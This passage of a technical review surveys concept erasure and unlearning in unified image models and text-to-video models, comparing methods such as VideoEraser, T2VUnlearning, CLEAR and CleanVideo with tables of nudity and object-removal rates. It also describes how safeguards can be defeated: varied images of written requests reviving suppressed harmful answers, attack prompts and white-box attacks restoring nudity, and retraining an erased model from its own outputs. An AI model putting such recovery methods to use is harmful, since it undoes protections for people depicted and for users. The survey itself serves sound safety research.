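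Janus-Pro shares less between recognition and generation, with only the language model used for both. The SigLIP encoder turns an uploaded picture into features for interpretation, while a separate tokeniser supplies the tokens for generation. Text and images also have separate output heads.

BAGEL, another open model, shares the fewest weights between recognition and drawing. It draws by flow matching and writes text token by token. All its tokens attend to one another in a single operation, but image generation has its own attention projections and feed-forward layers, much as FLUX.1's dual-stream blocks have separate weights for text and images. BAGEL's technical paper, *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025), credits this design with reducing conflict between the two tasks.

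Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, tested how much teaching a model to draw new subjects affects its ability to answer questions about images. They used LoRAs to teach four models to draw 19 new subjects, one after another, from 6 to 10 pictures each.

| Model | What both tasks share | Where the LoRA went | Change in understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | The whole transformer | Shared layers | −3.6 points |
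| OmniDiffusion | The whole transformer | Shared layers | −2.4 points |
| Janus-Pro | The language model, but not the image encoders | Shared layers | Almost none |
| BAGEL | One attention operation with separate weights | Generation-only attention weights | None |

BAGEL's result follows from the set-up, since its LoRA changed no weights used for understanding. Janus-Pro's result is more informative because its LoRA changed the layers shared by generation and understanding, yet barely affected understanding. That LoRA had 37.4 million parameters, about as many as Chameleon's.

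Erasing a concept may be harder to confine to drawing than teaching a new subject, because erasure changes how the model responds to an existing word that also appears in questions about pictures. Teaching a new subject attaches pictures to a new identifier.

### Drawing, recognising and discussing

"Erased" can mean different things in a model with two outputs:

| Goal | How to test it | A case where someone might want it |
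|---|---|---|
| The model cannot draw the concept | Ask for a picture | A trademarked character |
| The model cannot recognise it | Show pictures with and without it and ask which is which | A private person's face |
| The model cannot discuss it | Ask about it in text | Instructions for making a weapon |

Making a model unable to draw a private person and unable to recognise them serves the same purpose, but a model that shouldn't draw nudity still needs to recognise it. It has to do so to refuse an explicit photo or flag it for review, and to check its own finished pictures. It also has to understand a request for nudity in order to refuse it. Replacing the target with an anchor concept removes this last requirement, because a model that treats "nude" like "dressed" draws a dressed person instead of refusing. But if the same change affected how the model interprets images, it could describe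 an explicit photo as harmless.

A model may also still recognize something it no longer names. In *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) study models that take images as input but produce only text. They argue that fine-tuning the language part often teaches such a model to avoid a word but leaves its visual knowledge intact. The model might no longer name Alex Ferguson in a photo but still answer "yes" when asked whether the photo shows him, so testing it only with "Who is this?" would miss that it still recognizes him.

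Their method, HFRU, trains only the vision encoder. It begins with false captions, for example calling a dog a rabbit, to loosen the link between picture and word. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$R = -\lambda_1 \cdot (\text{mentions of the target or a synonym}) + \lambda_2 \cdot [\text{a broader term appears}]$$

The broader term, such as "animal" for "dog", plays the same role as an anchor concept in image generation. Without it, the model might name another object that isn't in the picture. Jia and colleagues report average forgetting and retention above 98% on object and face tests.

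Janus-Pro has some separate components for drawing and recognition. Text-to-image generation doesn't use the SigLIP encoder, so changing only that encoder could remove recognition of a concept without affecting drawing. Training only the image output head would leave text answers unchanged, but it's doubtful that the head has enough influence to erase a concept, since Fan and colleagues argue that the parameters that matter for erasure are in the language model itself. Chameleon and Liquid don't offer this separation.

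### What the erasure papers measured

Obliviate edits Janus-Pro's language model but leaves the SigLIP encoder, the encoder's connection to the language model and the text output head unchanged. Shakibania and colleagues tested the edited model on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture. Erasing up to five ImageNet classes lowered the score from 87.8 to about 87.5. Drawing declined more on GenEval, which tests whether a model can combine the objects, colours and positions in a prompt, with the score falling from 79.4 to about 74 or 75.

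The POPE result shows that the edit did little general damage to understanding. It doesn't show whether Janus-Pro can still recognise a tench, one of the erased classes. On a benchmark that covers 80 objects evenly, a drop in accuracy from 88% to 50%, or chance, on a single object would lower the average by only about half a point.

The main results for Liquid, which shares more between drawing and recognition, cover only generated images. EAR trains the query, key and value projections of Janus-Pro's language model. Fan and colleagues cite FID and CLIP score in their introduction as evidence of preserved ability, but these scores also measure only generated images.

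There is reason to expect some spillover, as with Z-Image's shared weights. If the word "tench" and a photo of a tench produce similar vectors somewhere in the language model, an edit that responds to the word will also respond to the photo. The separate encoders may keep these vectors dissimilar in the early layers, but the model must connect them at some point to name the fish.

A search of preprints on 4 December 2026 found no erasure method tested in both directions on the same unified model. The field still tends to treat drawing and recognition as separate problems. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, a survey by Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), gives one formula for lowering the match between an image and a concept in vision-language models and another for changing the predicted noise in diffusion models.

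The missing test would take little work. After erasing tench from Janus-Pro's image generation, one could show the model real photos of tench and similar fish, ask open and yes-or-no questions about them, and then ask about the fish in text alone. The similar fish are necessary because a model that always answered "no" would otherwise seem to have lost the concept of tench.

### Unlearning across text and pictures

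Vision-language models provide some evidence on whether unlearning spreads between modalities. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, trained three of them, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, to stop giving harmful answers. The loss was

$$L = -0.5\,L_{\text{CE}}(x_h, y_h) + L_{\text{CE}}(x_h, y_r) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{ref}}\;\|\;p_\theta\big)$$

where $x_h$ is a harmful request, $y_h$ a harmful answer and $y_r$ a refusal. The first term makes the harmful answer less likely and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third keeps the model close to the original on ordinary inputs.

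After training on text requests, all three models gave harmful answers to less than 0.5% of requests presented as images, as judged by the safety classifier LlamaGuard. Training on requests with images transferred less well to text-only requests. LLaVA still answered 13.9% of these harmfully, down from 36.1% before training, while the rate after training was 9.7% for IDEFICS and 2.8% for InstructBLIP. Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences to how each model connects vision to language. InstructBLIP passes each image through only 32 tokens, whereas LLaVA uses a small projection network to map visual features into the language model.

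LLaVA's remaining attack success rate is 40.3% under a cruder metric, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. Much of the gap between the two metrics comes from garbled answers that neither refuse nor help. Even the direction that looked safe was fragile, since more varied images of written requests brought back many of the suppressed answers.

These results are only indirect evidence about unified models. LLaVA takes both images and text as input but outputs only text, so suppressing a harmful answer in that output can cover both kinds of input. A unified model can express the same concept as image tokens or as text, and making some image tokens less likely doesn't directly make any word less likely. Unlearning may therefore spread less from drawing to recognition than it did between text and image inputs in LLaVA. The loss also trains the model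 to refuse, which requires recognising the request, so a low rate of harmful answers doesn't mean the knowledge has gone.

### Could surviving knowledge bring the concept back?

Unified models often fail to draw things that they know about, even without erasure. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GapEval, a benchmark of 646 questions that a model can answer in words or with a picture. On world knowledge, BAGEL answered 88% correctly in words and 59% in pictures, but only 52% both ways, so it failed to draw about four in ten of the answers that it could give in words. The team also fine-tuned models to change their knowledge in either understanding or generation, and found that the outdated knowledge often tended to persist in the other. If erasure behaves like these edits, a model that lost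 the ability to draw a concept would mostly keep the ability to recognize it.

In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested whether unified models use knowledge from their language side when they draw. They fine-tuned the language side of several models on profiles of invented people, such as Kaelorix, a blond boy who likes strawberries. They then asked for a picture of Kaelorix's favourite fruit, or for a portrait of the person with certain tastes. Janus-Pro drew the right thing in 4% of cases and BAGEL in 6%. When BAGEL wrote out its reasoning before drawing, its score rose to 44%.

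Surviving knowledge therefore seems unlikely to restore much of the erased concept unless the model reasons in writing. If it does, the outcome should depend on whether it writes the target's name, which the erasure covers, or a description such as "swirling brushstrokes in blue and yellow", which the erasure may not cover.

Niu and colleagues worked with new facts in models from which nothing had been erased. But a model learns a concept from words and pictures together during its original training, before the concept is erased. Old links between the words and pictures could make an erased concept easier to recover than a fact about Kaelorix, so the 4% and 6% may understate the risk.

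If an erased model can still recognise the target, that could also help someone retrain it to draw the target again. In another experiment, Niu and colleagues had BAGEL reason in writing, draw the result and judge its own pictures. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 accepted examples with the reasoning removed. Accuracy on pictures that required simple arithmetic rose from 7% to 29%. A user with an erased model's weights could similarly keep the few pictures in which it still recognises the target and train on those. Real photos of the target would probably work better, so recognition makes this attack more convenient but isn't essential.

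Recognition might also return from the generation side. In *What Generation Knows*, Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026) compared the internal features of the generation and understanding sides on 2,084 pairs of nearly identical pictures. In all six models they tested, the generation-side features picked up changes that the understanding side missed more often than the reverse. Feeding these features into the understanding side improved average benchmark scores by 3.6 to 6.0 points over ordinary fine-tuning. A model whose vision encoder no longer represents a face could perhaps regain recognition of it in the same way, if its generation-side encoder still represents the face.

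### Refusals in closed generators

The weights of GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image are not public. If a product built on such a model doesn't draw something a user requests, the language model may have been trained to refuse, a filter may have blocked the prompt or the finished picture, or the developer may have erased the concept from the generator. Users can't tell these cases apart, so the missing picture doesn't show that the concept was erased.

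Failed attempts to draw a concept aren't good evidence of erasure either. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image answered 95% of GapEval's world-knowledge questions correctly in words and 63% in pictures, and that gap can be explained without erasure. To tell erasure from filtering, an outside tester would need access to the generator without the surrounding filters, or a statement from the developer that it had changed the weights to remove the concept.

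## CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo and Wan: erasing from text-to-video models

CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo and Wan generate by denoising, as FLUX.1 does, so erasure losses written for images need little change. However, the video models denoise a whole clip at once. The new difficulties are the long prompts they expect, the compute needed to train on clips, and the need to keep neighbouring frames consistent.

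### How a clip becomes tokens

A video model's autoencoder compresses time as well as space. In CogVideoX, it shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and merges every four frames into one latent frame, except for the first frame, which it encodes alone. A 49-frame clip at 720 by 480 pixels becomes 13 latent frames of 90 by 60. The model divides each latent frame into 2 by 2 patches, giving 45 × 30 = 1,350 tokens, or 17,550 for the clip. Each token can attend to tokens at any position in any latent frame.

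The three models process the prompt differently. CogVideoX joins up to 226 T5 text tokens to the video tokens and runs full attention over the whole sequence (*T2VUnlearning*; Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). HunyuanVideo uses dual-stream blocks followed by single-stream blocks, as FLUX.1 does. Wan keeps separate cross-attention layers, so UCE's formula would at least apply to it. *T2VUnlearning* rules out UCE for recent video models on the grounds that they have no cross-attention, which is true of the two models it tested but not of Wan.

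Older video models such as AnimateDiff and LaVie are U-Nets. Their developers added motion layers to Stable Diffusion, so these models kept its cross-attention and CLIP text encoder.

### A text encoder edited on pictures

The first attempt at video erasure, a 2024 preprint, relied on this inheritance. In *Unlearning Concepts from Text-to-Video Diffusion Models*, Liu and Tan (2025) edited the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and put it into LaVie, without training on video.

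Their method takes four generated pictures of the target and reverses ordinary training. With $\beta$ for the encoder's weights and $c_\beta(y)$ for its output on the target's name $y$, each update moves $\beta$ in the direction that increases

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_\beta(y))\|$$

The text then becomes less and less useful to the frozen U-Net for denoising pictures of the target. Training makes five passes over four pictures in batches of two, which is only ten updates, and takes about 100 seconds on an RTX 3070, a consumer graphics card.

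In the sample videos, erasing Snoopy replaced him with the shadow of a wolf. Erasing the Eiffel Tower removed it from behind a butterfly and also turned Tokyo Tower into an ordinary building, while Times Square and a jungle river looked unaffected. When Liu and Tan erased "jazz" using pictures of saxophones and musicians, the model still drew a person dancing jazz, so the choice of pictures can determine which meaning of a word is erased. These are single examples, with no error rates or comparison with another method.

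The same shortcut works for a transformer only if it shares exactly the same text encoder with an image model. TEA's edited encoders transferred from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to FLUX.1 because the two models share text encoders, and CogVideoX also encodes its prompts with T5.

### SAFREE and VideoEraser: intervening during generation

SAFREE (Yoon et al., 2024) mainly edits the prompt's embeddings. It finds tokens close to the target concept and projects the concept's direction out of them. It became the standard baseline for video because it needs no training and already had results on CogVideoX.

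Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoEraser*, combine a similar adjustment of the prompt with a correction at every denoising step. The adjustment works on averages. Let $e_p$ be the average of the prompt's token vectors and $e_c$ that of the target's, and let $P_p$ and $P_c$ project onto the lines through them. For each token $i$ in the prompt, VideoEraser does the following:

1. It masks the token, encodes the prompt again and averages the result to get $e_p^{(i)}$.
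2. It computes $r_i = \|(I - P_c)\,e_p^{(i)}\| \,/\, \|(I - P_c)\,e_p\|$, which rises if the prompt moves away from the target when the token is missing.
3. If $r_i$ is at least 1.01, it replaces the token's vector $x$ with $P_p(I - P_c)\,x$. Otherwise it keeps the vector.

The last step doesn't remove the target completely. Suppose the target's direction is $(1, 0)$, the prompt's average is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the token for "Van Gogh" is $(1, 0.5)$. Removing the target's direction from the token leaves $(0, 0.5)$. Projecting this onto the prompt's average, which should keep the token in line with the rest of the prompt, gives $(0.24, 0.32)$. The first component rises from 0 to 0.24 because the average still contains some of the target.

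The correction extends classifier-free guidance with a term that pushes away from the target $c$. With $p$ for the adjusted prompt and $\alpha$ for the guidance scale,

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + \alpha\,\big[\,(\epsilon(p) - \epsilon(\varnothing)) - \mu\,(\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing))\,\big], \qquad \mu = w_0\,\frac{k}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\big|\epsilon^f(p) - \epsilon^f(c)\big|$$

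Here $k$ counts the steps taken so far out of $T$, $F$ is the number of frames, and $w_0$ is 1,000. The factor $k/T$ makes the correction start at zero and grow, so it doesn't disturb the layout that forms in the early steps. A momentum term carries part of each correction into the next step. Averaging over frames gives every frame the same $\mu$, so the method doesn't correct neighbouring frames with very different strengths. If the average difference exceeds a threshold, $\mu$ is set to zero, because the prompt probably has little to do with the target.

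Xu and colleagues present $\mu$ as a defence against prompts that imitate the target, but it would fail if the two predictions were identical, because $\mu$ would be zero and the sampler would generate the target with ordinary guidance. In practice, this weakness is limited to nearly identical predictions. Halfway through generation, an average difference of 0.002 already gives $\mu = 1$.

The main experiments use AnimateDiff, one of the older U-Nets. The table shows how strongly the target remains, in percent:

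| Task on AnimateDiff | Unedited | Negative prompt | SAFREE | VideoEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten objects | 77.4 | 10.9 | 45.0 | 3.5 |
| Five painters' styles | 93.0 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 55.0 |
| Five celebrities | 59.6 | 10.8 | 51.8 | 5.0 |
| Violence, pornography and other harmful content | 72.9 | 68.8 | 48.9 | 37.9 |
| Mean of the four | 75.7 | 40.1 | 53.7 | 25.3 |

The paper's abstract claims an average reduction of 46% "compared to baselines". The table reproduces this figure if the baseline is the mean of negative prompting and SAFREE, since VideoEraser's 25.3% is 46% lower than their mean of 46.9%. Compared with the unedited model, the reduction is 67%.

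Both averages combine different kinds of measurements. The object score is a classifier's probability, the celebrity score counts a detector's matches, and GPT-4o rates the toxicity of harmful content. For styles, GPT-4o picks one of five painters. Random guessing would pick the target a fifth of the time, so the lowest realistic score is about 20%. VideoEraser's 55% is still far above that, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well on abstract concepts.

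Recognition of other objects fell from 71.8% to 60.1% with VideoEraser, 59.0% with negative prompting and 44.6% with SAFREE. In the ablation, the target score fell from 73.9% to 11.9% with the guidance alone, 48.4% with the prompt adjustment alone and 3.9% with both. The prompt adjustment alone also lowered recognition of other concepts to 49.7%, although it is meant to change only the relevant tokens. Generation takes 1.4 times as long because each step needs a third prediction.

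### T2VUnlearning: training on long prompts

Ye and colleagues fine-tune the video model itself with ESD's negative guidance. CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo define velocity differently. With $x_0$ for the clip's latent and $\epsilon$ for noise,

$$\text{CogVideoX:}\quad x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t\,\epsilon, \quad v = a_t\,\epsilon - b_t x_0$$

$$\text{HunyuanVideo:}\quad x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \quad v = \epsilon - x_0$$

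where $a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$. (The paper's main text swaps clip and noise in the first velocity, but its appendix has the version given here.) In CogVideoX the noise is $b_t x_t + a_t v$, so ESD's formula keeps its form when velocities replace noise predictions, as it did in FLUX.1. Both models therefore use the same erasure loss, $L_{\text{unlearn}}$, which is the velocity version of ESD's loss that EraseAnything uses, with $\eta$ again setting the strength.

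ESD's usual training prompts don't suit video models. After Ye and colleagues erased "beagle dog" using just that phrase, the model still generated a beagle for "a beagle dog running on a grassy lawn". Video models normally receive long prompts expanded by a language model, and the erasure training hadn't included the target in prompts like these. T2VUnlearning therefore uses an uncensored version of Llama 3 to write detailed training prompts that include the target.

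Those prompts introduce another risk, because the model may forget lawns along with beagles. The method limits this with a mask. Averaging the attention-map columns for "beagle" and applying a threshold gives a mask $M$ of the places where the beagle is. The trainable parts are small linear adapters that modify the video tokens after each attention layer. A second loss penalises whatever the adapters output outside the mask:

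$$L_{\text{loc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\big\|\,o^l \odot (1 - M)\,\big\|_2^2$$

Here $o^l$ is the adapter's output at layer $l$ of $N$. Z-Erase does the opposite in Z-Image, applying its update only to text tokens.

A third loss preserves one related concept $c_{\text{pr}}$, such as "person" when the target is nudity, or another public figure when it is a face. On clips $x^{\text{pr}}$ generated for that concept, the edited model should predict what the original did:

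$$L_{\text{pre}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,v_\theta(x^{\text{pr}}_t, c_{\text{pr}}) - v_{\theta^*}(x^{\text{pr}}_t, c_{\text{pr}})\,\big\|_2^2$$

Only HunyuanVideo gets this loss. The complete objectives are

$$L_{\text{CogVideoX}} = L_{\text{unlearn}} + L_{\text{loc}}, \qquad L_{\text{Hunyuan}} = L_{\text{unlearn}} + 5\,L_{\text{loc}} + 5\,L_{\text{pre}}$$

with $\eta = 7$ for CogVideoX, and 3 for nudity or 5 for faces in HunyuanVideo. Training takes two to four hours on one V100 GPU.

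The table gives the percentage of frames in which NudeNet detected nudity. The detailed prompts come from the same kind of language-model rewriting as the training prompts.

| Method | Detailed prompts: CogVideoX-2B | CogVideoX-5B | HunyuanVideo | Ring-A-Bell: CogVideoX-2B | CogVideoX-5B | HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 57.1 | 61.8 | 78.1 | 30.3 | 42.5 | 69.9 |
| Negative prompt | 36.0 | 46.4 | 55.4 | 11.8 | 14.9 | 56.7 |
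| SAFREE | 32.4 | 35.1 | 48.4 | 14.2 | 10.6 | 50.5 |
| T2VUnlearning | 19.7 | 16.5 | 12.7 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 20.7 |

Ye and colleagues claim to remove over 76% of nudity, but the six reductions range from 65% to 94%. The method clearly outperforms SAFREE throughout. On human-written prompts from SafeSora, a safety dataset for video models, the method removed over 80% of the detections in HunyuanVideo.

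The ablation on HunyuanVideo shows what each part contributes. "Object class" measures whether the model draws ordinary objects that a prompt names, using VBench, a benchmark for video generation:

| Version | Frames with nudity | Object class |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 12.7% | 87.0 |
| Without detailed training prompts | 50.7% | 86.2 |
| Without the mask loss | 0.5% | 81.8 |
| Without the preservation loss | 8.4% | 68.4 |

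Detailed prompts make the largest difference. Without them, the fine-tuned model does no better than SAFREE. Preserving the single concept "person" also protects many other concepts. Without that step, the object score falls by almost 19 points.

CogVideoX lacks that protection, and its results suggest that erasure harms other concepts without it. Erasing an object from CogVideoX-2B reduced recognition of the target from 78.4% to 7.6%, but also reduced recognition of the other nine objects from 78.4% to 54.0%. In the face experiments, the four public figures not targeted for erasure kept about 73% of their original similarity score in CogVideoX-2B, 66% in CogVideoX-5B and 92% in HunyuanVideo. Ye and colleagues attribute HunyuanVideo's result to the model's robustness, but they also report that it is especially prone to forgetting related concepts without the preservation loss, so the loss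 is a more likely explanation.

### CLEAR: a different layer for each concept

Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, intervene in the T5-based text encoder rather than the video transformer. They argue that different concepts become easy to separate from their surroundings at different layers, so an erasure method should choose the layer for each target. Their method, CLEAR, chooses the layer during training.

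CLEAR starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as a stunt performer over a desert with and without a parachute. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the encoder's activations as a few active features out of many. For each feature $i$, it compares the activation on prompts without the target, $f^{\text{neg}}_i$, with the largest such activation:

$$m_i = 1 - \frac{f^{\text{neg}}_i}{\max_k f^{\text{neg}}_k}$$

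A weight near 1 marks a feature as specific to the target. At the same time, CLEAR keeps an adjustable preference for every layer. A loss compares the activity of the target's features with that of shared ones and raises the preference for layers where the target's features dominate. After training, CLEAR keeps only the preferred layer and subtracts the target's features there:

$$h' = h - \gamma\,W_{\text{dec}}(f \odot m)$$

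Here $h$ is the layer's activation, $f$ holds its features and $W_{\text{dec}}$ turns features back into activations. The default $\gamma$ is 10, so CLEAR subtracts ten times the estimated target component.

As printed, CLEAR's formula could also subtract concepts other than the target. If the prompts without a parachute never mention a lighthouse, the lighthouse feature also has zero activation on those prompts and gets a weight of 1, so CLEAR would subtract lighthouses too. The main results don't include recognition rates for other concepts, which would show whether this happens.

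Xie and colleagues erased ten objects from CogVideoX-2B and from Wan2.2-5B. The table gives the percentage of frames that still contain the target, and an automatic score for image quality:

| Method | CogVideoX-2B: target | Image quality | Wan2.2-5B: target | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 56.2 | 0.551 | 61.8 | 0.691 |
| Negative prompt | 26.9 | 0.511 | 54.3 | 0.664 |
| SAFREE | 14.6 | 0.452 | 28.1 | 0.630 |
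| T2VUnlearning | 7.4 | 0.391 | 24.5 | 0.665 |
| CLEAR | 7.1 | 0.468 | 12.8 | 0.703 |

CLEAR reduced the nudity rate in Wan from 67.3% to 11.1%, compared with 18.6% for T2VUnlearning and 48.7% for SAFREE. In CogVideoX-2B, the rate was 14.6% with CLEAR and 19.2% with VideoEraser. For celebrities, CLEAR and T2VUnlearning performed nearly the same in Wan, reducing facial similarity from 0.496 to 0.015 and 0.022, respectively. In CogVideoX-2B, VideoEraser achieved lower facial similarity than CLEAR (0.114 against 0.180). CLEAR also separated the styles of five painters from scene content better than the other methods in Wan.

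The evidence for CLEAR's method of choosing layers is less convincing. Xie and colleagues also searched by hand at intervals of four layers and found settings that erased more than CLEAR's choice for all three concepts they tried. For nudity, layer 16 left 4.2%, while CLEAR's choice, layer 18, left 10.9% but gave better image quality. A separate test of layers gives 32.9% for layer 18. In that test, layers 2 to 16 removed most nudity, but the score for how well the video matches its prompt fell from 23.1 to 11.0 or lower. Those layers seem to erase nudity by damaging the prompt as a whole. CLEAR's search may mainly find a tolerable compromise with much less work than trying all 24 layers.

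CLEAR's trade-off between removing nudity and matching the prompt is sensitive to $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 8$, it leaves 28.4% of nudity, and at 12 it leaves 3.2% but nearly halves the prompt-match score. Simply subtracting the average difference between the two sets of prompts leaves 24.5%, with a slightly better prompt match than CLEAR at $\gamma = 8$. The sparse features may add less than they appear to in the comparison at the default strength.

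### CleanVideo: a gate for place, time and prompt

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CleanVideo*, object to applying the same correction everywhere. In a video, the target takes shape gradually during denoising and occupies different places in different frames. CleanVideo therefore inserts small trainable modules into the transformer's blocks and leaves the original weights frozen. Each module changes an activation $h$ to

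$$h' = h + R^{T}\big(g \odot (Ah + b - Rh)\big)$$

The matrix $R$ selects a few directions in the activation $h$. $Rh$ is the current value along those directions, $Ah + b$ is the target value, and the gate $g$ sets how far the current value moves toward the target. Suppose the activation is $(4, 3)$, $R$ selects the first number, and the target is 1. A fully open gate ($g = 1$) gives $(1, 3)$, and a gate of 0.1 gives $(3.7, 3)$. The second number stays at 3 in both cases because $R$ doesn't select it.

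The gate is the product of three values between 0 and 1. One depends on the video token and the prompt together, one on the denoising step, and one on the prompt alone. If all three are 0.9, the gate is 0.73, but if one drops to 0.1, the gate falls to 0.08. A prompt about a woman on a beach may make the prompt-only value high, but the gate stays low unless the video tokens also indicate nudity.

GPT-5.1 writes the training prompts in pairs of a target prompt and a harmless one, for example a naked woman swimming at sunset and the same woman in a swimsuit. The erasure loss trains the modified model, when given the target prompt, to match the velocity the frozen model predicts for the harmless prompt, as in Concept Ablation. A preservation loss, $\|g\|^2$, pushes the gates toward zero on harmless prompts. A third loss spreads the erasure across all the directions in $R$.

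Liao and colleagues ran four baselines on the same three transformers. These are the percentages of videos with nudity:

| Prompts and model | Unedited | Negative prompt | SAFREE | VideoEraser | T2VUnlearning | CleanVideo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSora, CogVideoX-2B | 20.3 | 22.7 | 17.1 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| SafeSora, CogVideoX-5B | 20.4 | 19.6 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| SafeSora, HunyuanVideo | 26.8 | 24.6 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 17.8 | 7.5 |
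| Ring-A-Bell, CogVideoX-2B | 32.7 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 9.6 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Ring-A-Bell, CogVideoX-5B | 39.9 | 39.7 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| Ring-A-Bell, HunyuanVideo | 61.6 | 58.4 | 55.3 | 34.7 | 37.3 | 7.9 |

CleanVideo's advantage is greatest on HunyuanVideo. Removing the gate on that model raised the nudity rate on ordinary prompts from 7.5% to 14.2%, which is still about the same as VideoEraser's rate. Much of the result therefore comes from redirecting the target to a matched harmless scene, and the rest comes from the gate.

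In tests of style erasure, GPT-4o chose the erased painter in an average of 30.8% of frames across the three models after CleanVideo, 37.8% after T2VUnlearning and 43.7% after VideoEraser. All three rates are closer to the 20% expected from random answers than VideoEraser's own result on AnimateDiff is. CleanVideo can also erase several concepts with one set of modules. When five objects were erased together from CogVideoX-2B, CleanVideo left 4.0% recognisable, compared with 32.1% for T2VUnlearning.

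Attackers with access to the model's internals could still recover nudity. Two such attacks produced it in 22% and 28% of cases after CleanVideo, and in 27% and 33% after T2VUnlearning. These tests cover only attackers who leave the added modules in place, but anyone can remove the modules if the weights are open.

### Comparing results and video quality

CogVideoX-2B is the one model that three of these studies share. The table shows the percentage of erased objects still recognised, and of nudity on Ring-A-Bell prompts:

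| Method | Objects: Ye and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Nudity: Ye and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.4 | 56.2 | 83.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 32.7 |
| Negative prompt | 51.4 | 26.9 | 36.6 | 11.8 | – | 29.7 |
| SAFREE | 38.4 | 14.6 | 51.9 | 14.2 | – | 14.8 |
| VideoEraser | – | – | 9.0 | – | – | 9.6 |
| T2VUnlearning | 7.6 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 | – | 5.8 |
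| CLEAR | – | 7.1 | – | – | 22.2 | – |
| CleanVideo | – | – | 1.4 | – | – | 3.5 |

The three groups report similar results for T2VUnlearning, which is unusual in this literature. They disagree about how well SAFREE erases objects and how well negative prompting removes nudity. CLEAR matches T2VUnlearning on objects but looks much weaker against attack prompts. VideoEraser's results on AnimateDiff carry over fairly well to this transformer, where it leaves 9.0% of objects. They carry over less well to HunyuanVideo, where it removes 44% of the nudity that Ring-A-Bell prompts produce, compared with about 70% in AnimateDiff.

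T2VUnlearning reduces image quality the most in CogVideoX-2B. In Xie and colleagues' tests, it lowered the quality score by 29% on the object task and 19% on the nudity task, while VideoEraser and CLEAR lowered it by 2% to 3% on nudity. In Wan, T2VUnlearning lowered the score by less than 4% on either task. The smaller model may be easier to damage, and settings chosen for CogVideoX without a preservation loss may be too aggressive. With SAFREE, HunyuanVideo's pictures stay sharp but often show the wrong thing. Ye and colleagues found that the object score fell from 88.6 to 48.5, partly because people appeared in place of the objects named in the prompt.

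CleanVideo has the most complete quality test, with all 16 VBench measures on harmless prompts. In CogVideoX-2B, image quality fell from 0.612 to 0.578 and the score for human actions from 0.938 to 0.895, so erasure also makes some videos of clothed people worse. Recognition of other objects fell only slightly, from 73.7% to 71.6%, compared with 66.9% under T2VUnlearning and 60.1% under VideoEraser. Generating the SafeSora videos took 47 minutes instead of 43.

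Erasure degrades motion least. In Xie and colleagues' tests, motion smoothness stayed within about 0.02 of the original for every method. That score compares neighbouring frames, so it can't detect an erased concept that slowly returns over a clip, a problem that FADE and *EraseAnything++* address directly.

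## Erased concepts that return in later frames, and concepts that are movements

Frame reactivation occurs when an erased concept is absent at the start of a clip but appears later. Most video studies report percentages averaged over all frames, which can hide this.

In a hypothetical 49-frame clip, an erased parachute appears only in frames 30 to 34. The per-frame score is 5/49, or about 10%, which looks like successful erasure, but a viewer still sees a parachute. A hundred such clips would also score about 10%, even though erasure failed in all of them. The score would be about the same if ten clips showed a parachute throughout and the other ninety never did.

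### Why a concept might return, and how to measure it

*PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026), by the team behind CLEAR, attributes the problem to attention across frames, as does *EraseAnything++*. If an edit removes the parachute from most frames but leaves a trace in one, the tokens of the other frames can pick up that trace when they attend to it in the next block. This can recur in every block and at every denoising step.

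The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the concept returning late. In CogVideoX, attention between frames runs in both directions, so a trace of the concept can spread from the last frame to the first as easily as from the first to the last. Some concepts may return late because the prompt places them late in the video. If the prompt describes a skydiver opening a parachute halfway through, the parachute is missing from the early frames even with the unedited model.

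Two papers propose measures that an average can't replace. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, subtract the average from the highest frame. With $s_f$ for a detector's score on frame $f$ of $F$,

$$\text{reactivation gap} = \max_f s_f - \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} s_f$$

The concept drift rate in *EraseAnything++* considers only clips whose first 10% of frames are clean, and gives the share of these in which the concept appears later. The measures treat variations of the invented clip very differently:

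| Where the parachute shows | Average | Reactivation gap | Concept drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames 30 to 34 | 10% | 90 points | Counts as a failure |
| Frames 1 to 5 | 10% | 90 points | Leaves the clip out |
| Every frame | 100% | 0 points | Leaves the clip out |

Only the drift rate matches the definition of frame reactivation, because the gap doesn't require a clip to start without the target. Neither measure works alone, because a clip that shows the target throughout gets a perfect score on the gap and isn't counted in the drift rate.

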